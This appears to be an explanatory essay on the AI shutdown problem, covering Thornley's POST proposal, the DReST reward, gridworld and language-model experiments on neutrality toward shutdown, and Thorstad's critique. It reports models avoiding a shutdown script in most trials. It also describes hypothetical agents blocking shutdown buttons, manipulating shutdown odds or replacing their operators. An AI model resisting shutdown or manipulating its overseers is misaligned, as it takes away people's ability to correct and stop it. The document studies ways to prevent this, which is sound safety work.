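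An agent with a single aim that is unsure which committee member is right would differ from an agent with two conflicting objectives in how much it would give up for information. Suppose answer X is two points better than answer Y if the first member is right and two points worse if the second is right, and each is equally likely to be right. Without more information, both answers give the same result on average. Learning which member was right would gain the agent an average of one point, so it should be willing to give up as much as one point to find out. An agent with two accurate but conflicting objectives would have nothing to learn and no reason to give up any points.

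The name "preference gap" reasonably describes what an agent prefers on its present evidence, but it is misleading if it suggests that the gap will last. A designer who wants an agent to have no preference about shutdown needs a lasting gap. An agent whose gap comes from uncertainty has a reason to look for the evidence that would end it, and could then prefer either option.

Within a single training run, the two kinds of gap may be equally stable, because developers usually freeze the reward models and give them no new evidence. The difference appears when developers collect more comparisons and retrain the reward models on them.

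## Does the trained policy keep the gap, and would it accept shutdown?

A committee that vetoes updates has preference gaps during training, but developers deploy only the policy, which may have learned complete preferences. None of the veto experiments described so far included a sweetening test on the finished policy.

### What a veto on updates leaves behind

Suppose a policy can finish a task in a short run or ask for a longer one, and it chooses the longer run with probability p. One committee member scores the policy 10(1 − p) and the other scores it 10p. Any change to p lowers one of these scores, so the committee vetoes it and p stays where it started. If p started at 50%, the trained policy looks undecided, but if it started at 99%, the trained policy almost always takes the longer run. The committee has the same gap in both cases, but only the first policy's behavior reflects it.

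The veto therefore preserves indecision but can't create it. If a policy strongly favours long runs at the start, training would have to push it towards the middle to make it undecided, and the veto blocks that change because it lowers the second member's score.

### Preferences only between runs of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training the gap into the agent directly. The target is POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one complete run of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST agent ranks runs of the same length but has a preference gap between runs of different lengths, which here means that it chooses between them at random.

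POST is meant as a third line of defense, in case developers fail to make an agent want what people want and also fail to make it averse to resisting shutdown. It therefore has to work even for an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

One worry is that such an agent would treat a shutdown order as a choice between a short run and a long one, and toss a coin. Thornley replies that a competent agent never faces that choice in the outside world, because it can't be certain how long it will run. Resisting might make early shutdown 1% likely and allowing it might make it 99% likely, but both lengths remain possible either way. The agent is choosing between two gambles over the same lengths, and POST allows it to have preferences between those. The rest of the argument has four steps:

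1. With some further conditions, POST implies that the agent has no preference between gambles that don't cover the same lengths.
2. A competent agent doesn't pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. Someone who is happy to let a wheel choose their ice cream won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel.
3. The agent therefore never pays to make one run length more likely than another. Thornley calls this Neutrality. It is the principle that made the agent leave the button alone in the earlier example, where blocking lost one unit whenever shutdown came.
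4. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. A neutral agent therefore allows shutdown.

Neutrality gives no answer when one action is better for short runs and another is better for long ones. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 immediately, or invest and earn $3 if it is still running later but nothing if it isn't. Thornley adds conditions under which the agent adds up its utilities across run lengths without weighting them by probability:

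choose X over Y if u₁(X) + u₂(X) > u₁(Y) + u₂(Y)

Here u₁ is the utility of an action if the run is short, and u₂ is its utility if the run is long. If a dollar counts the same in a short run as in a long one, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

This is the mean rule, applied to a committee with one member for each run length. As Thornley acknowledges, the agent has complete preferences over the gambles it faces once deployed. POST's contribution is that these preferences don't depend on how likely each run length is.

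The same sum also shows where the argument can fail. Suppose allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one, while resisting gives 0 and 10. The 10 is high because an agent that resisted and survived would have learned that it was powerful. Resisting then scores 10, and allowing shutdown scores 4. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power. In Thornley's example, that effort raises the chance of a long run only from 10% to 10.01%. Such minimal resistance is a plausible guess about typical cases, but it isn't guaranteed.

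An agent could also resist shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of its only shutdown button. Thornley proposes having several ways to shut it down.

### A reward for varying the length

Ordinary training tends to remove random choice. If an agent can always tell what situation it is in, there is a best policy that takes the same action every time. The DReST reward (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories) avoids this by making the agent repeat the same task without remembering its earlier choices, and paying it less for repeating a length. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin worth c is

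λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where:

- m is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose
- a is the number of earlier rounds in which it chose that length
- k is the number of lengths available
- λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run. If the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 4 in a long run, collecting either one earns 1 before the discount. The exponent compares how often the agent has chosen a length with that length's equal share of the earlier rounds.

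With λ = 0.9, two lengths and 32 rounds, an agent that always takes the best of the long runs earns a total reward of about 15.9. An agent that tosses a coin each round to choose the length, then takes the best run of that length, earns about 32.7 on average. Strict alternation would earn slightly more, but the agent can't alternate because it doesn't remember which length it chose last.

The formula also builds in resistance to sweetening. If the value of the long run's coin rises from 4 to 8, m rises with it, so the reward for collecting the coin stays at 1. But taking a worse coin than the best available at the same length still lowers the agent's reward. DReST thus rewards the pattern that defines a gap, without using a committee or a veto.

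### Results in gridworlds

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, Thornley et al. first tried DReST on very simple agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the experiments to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their agents collected coins on five-by-five grids. Each run ended after a set number of steps unless the agent stepped on a button that delayed shutdown.

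Cullen and colleagues measured neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. The table shows averages on grids the agents had not seen in training. PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms.

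| Training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79% to 21% on a single grid, so the DReST agents still favored one option but did not always choose it. They were also more useful than the ordinary-reward agents on new grids, which surprised the researchers. On the training grids, the PPO agent with the ordinary reward had been more useful, at 0.95 against 0.89. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly keeps an agent from overfitting to its training grids.

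Agents were more neutral on new grids when they had trained on more varied ones. After 20 million steps with PPO, agents trained on 34 grids scored 0.52 for neutrality on new grids. Adding rotated, reflected and shifted copies, for 976 grids in total, raised the score to 0.81.

### Results with language models

Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of such grids. On 1,000 test prompts, the model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. The same model trained with an ordinary reward chose the long run every time. The coins in the test prompts were worth more than any in training, so the model had not simply memorized particular values.

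They then offered both models a chance to influence the person who would decide when to shut them down. In their example, influencing this person raised the expected number of coins from 23.5 to 24.5 by making a long run more likely. But it lowered the number from 21 to 8 if the run was short, and from 46 to 30 if it was long. The model with ordinary training chose to influence the person in 91% of 100 prompts, and the DReST model did so in 47%. The 47% result is weak evidence of neutrality, because a model that had merely learned to answer two-way questions at random would score about 50%.

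A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a more convincing test, which uses two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and prompts about ordinary work. In one prompt, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of early shutdown, where the speech would score 4, and a 40% chance of late shutdown, where it would score 9. The model can spend time changing the odds to 30% and 70%, but the speech would then score 3 or 8. This raises the expected score from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximized its expected score would change the odds. A neutral model would not, because the speech would score one point lower whether shutdown came early or late.

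| Model | Chance of choosing the long run | Average chance of paying to influence shutdown | Prompts on which paying was the likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 99.5% | 62.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen, after | 48.7% | 29.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama, before DReST | 78.9% | 41.8% | 53.0% |
| Llama, after | 50.2% | 22.7% | 0.0% |

The first column comes from separate prompts in which the model chose a run. A strict veto on changes in run length would have left Qwen at 99.5%. DReST brought Qwen close to an even split, and Qwen still almost never picked the worse of two equally long runs.

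Random answering can't explain the second column, because both trained models fell well below 50%. DReST training included no questions about shutdown odds, so the effect carried over from choices between definite runs to choices between gambles. The effect was incomplete, because a model that drew its answers from these probabilities would still give something up to change those odds in roughly a quarter of cases, and neutrality means never doing so.

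Further tests suggest that Llama may have learned to leave the shutdown odds as they are, which is closer to status-quo attachment than to a preference gap. A neutral agent should influence shutdown when doing so would improve the score at both lengths. Qwen usually favored doing so, but Llama became reluctant. Llama was also reluctant when influencing shutdown carried no penalty, while Qwen was close to indifferent.

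In all these tests, the language models answered multiple-choice questions. Nobody interrupted a trained model during real work and told it to stop.

### A committee indexed by shutdown time

Designers could also build vetoes into the agent, where they would still operate after training. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an agent made of two subagents that have different goals and must agree on every action. If either objects, the agent takes a default action.

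A simple version has one member for each shutdown time. The first scores 10 times the chance of early shutdown, and the second scores 10 times the chance of late shutdown. From even odds, the scores are as follows:

| Action | Early member | Late member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 5 | 5 | (baseline) |
| Block the button | 1 | 9 | Early member vetoes |
| Press the button | 9 | 1 | Late member vetoes |

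The committee leaves the button alone, as its designers would want. But the odds can also change without the committee doing anything. The button's battery may run down, or the operators may become less watchful, so that the scores drift to (3, 7). What happens next depends on which state counts as the baseline. Suppose the committee can stop or reverse the drift at no cost:

| Baseline | It foresees a drift to (3, 7) | The odds have already reached (3, 7) |
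|---|---|---|
| Original odds | Stops the drift | Restores (5, 5) |
| Present odds | Stops the drift | Leaves them alone |
| Odds if it does nothing | Allows the drift | Leaves them alone |

The first two baselines are dangerous when the drift comes from people changing their minds. If the operators notice a problem and are about to shut the agent down, the odds are moving toward something like (9, 1), and the committee will try to keep them at (5, 5). A commenter on *The Shutdown Problem Three Theorems* argued that an agent that guarded fixed odds might replace its operators with a random-number generator, since people are the most likely cause of a change. Another participant agreed that nobody wants an agent to hold the odds constant in every situation.

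The third baseline lets the operators act but also lets the button fail. Once the battery is dead, the late member vetoes replacing it.

Trading between situations is also a problem. Suppose two situations are equally common, and long runs are more valuable in the first and short runs in the second. A policy that blocks the button in the first and presses it in the second has average scores of (5, 5). If the members compare averages, neither objects, and if both also value the extra work, both gain. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* warns about this maneuver, in which an agent manipulates the button without changing the overall odds of shutdown.

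These difficulties arise because the members score the odds. Each member could instead score how well the agent does at one particular run length. In the earlier button example, blocking loses one unit at either length, so both members veto it. A drift in the odds changes neither score, so the committee has no reason to respond to it, and in this way it implements Neutrality. The committee would not repair a broken button either, because the repair would use resources at both lengths and change only the odds.

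If each of these members has a strict veto and taking $1 now is the default, the short-run member blocks the investment that pays $3 later. Thornley's agent makes the investment because it adds the members' scores together. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* points out that giving every subagent a veto doesn't settle how far the agent pursues each one's goals.

### Is the gap worth its cost?

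Thorstad questions whether POST is needed and whether its drawbacks are acceptable. Thorstad objects that the theorem about shutdown in Thornley's *The shutdown problem* (2024) describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but may still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent that cares about what people want may prefer to stop once it receives a shutdown request, because it learns from the request that they think something is wrong.

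One can reply that POST is for agents that don't care about people. Thorstad accepts that a request would not motivate such an agent, but wants an argument that developers are likely to build one.

Experiments haven't settled whether a trained model would accept shutdown. Thorstad discusses a study of thirteen models that learned, partway through a list of mathematics problems, that a script was about to shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so unclear instructions may have caused much of the resistance. Thorstad adds that no harm was at stake in the task, so it provides little evidence of what a model would do in a catastrophe.

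Thorstad also criticizes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. In a new situation, most such goals favor staying on. Thorstad replies that trained networks do generalize, and that a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. This also supports the case for POST, because if training did not constrain behavior in new situations, an agent trained to be neutral would have no tendency to remain so. The DReST agents stayed fairly neutral on new grids.

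The objection about what neutrality sacrifices is harder to answer. Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will have more money if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail. That person wrongly ignores that not paying makes jail more likely, and a neutral agent likewise ignores that it could make a longer and more productive run more likely.

Thornley had already considered a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Refusing is a mistake because the owner would rather lose $10 than have the windshield smashed. A POST agent doesn't prefer a long run with one fewer paperclip to a short run, so refusing is not a mistake by its own preferences.

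This reply shows that the agent is consistent, but the user may still be worse off. If the best short run collects 2 coins and the best long run collects 100, an agent that chooses each length half the time averages 51, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Both get a perfect usefulness score because the score takes the length as given, a limitation Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. As Thorstad notes, the number of coins lost can grow without limit. When the agent chooses between two lengths equally often, though, the loss never exceeds half of what it could have collected.

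Deployed agents should lose less than this, if Thornley is right that they will face gambles instead of choosing a length outright. They would then lose whatever they could have gained by giving something up for more time, which is half a point in the speech example. Operators who want a longer run can also extend it themselves. Whether the remaining loss is acceptable depends on how likely agents without POST are to resist shutdown, which Thorstad and Thornley disagree about.

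### What attachment would do when the order arrives

An agent attached to the status quo could pass many of the same tests as a neutral one. It would neither block the shutdown button nor press it, since both are changes. But if someone orders it to stop in the middle of a task, it may carry on, because continuing is now the status quo. For example, an agent that prefers obeying to continuing by three points, but switches only for a gain of more than four, will carry on with the task.

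Cutting the power might still work. If the agent is reluctant only to make changes itself, it has no reason to interfere. But if it also counts a change made by others as a four-point loss, it would give up almost four points to stop them from cutting the power.

Lacking a preference between shutting down and continuing does not guarantee that an agent will obey a shutdown command either. Take the committee that scores the odds again, and suppose the agent must run a script to shut itself down. Running the script scores (10, 0) and continuing scores (0, 10). The late member vetoes the script if continuing is the default, while the early member vetoes continuing if running the script is the default. The members and their gap are the same in both cases, so only the default determines whether the agent shuts down.

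Cullen and colleagues therefore define a lack of preference as choosing at random, not as keeping the status quo. They do so mainly because random choice, together with the condition about not bribing the ice-cream seller, lets them prove that an agent won't give anything up to change when it shuts down. This doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey a shutdown command, because Neutrality does not say which to choose when stopping and continuing require the same sacrifice. Developers would also have to train the agent to run the shutdown script when told to.
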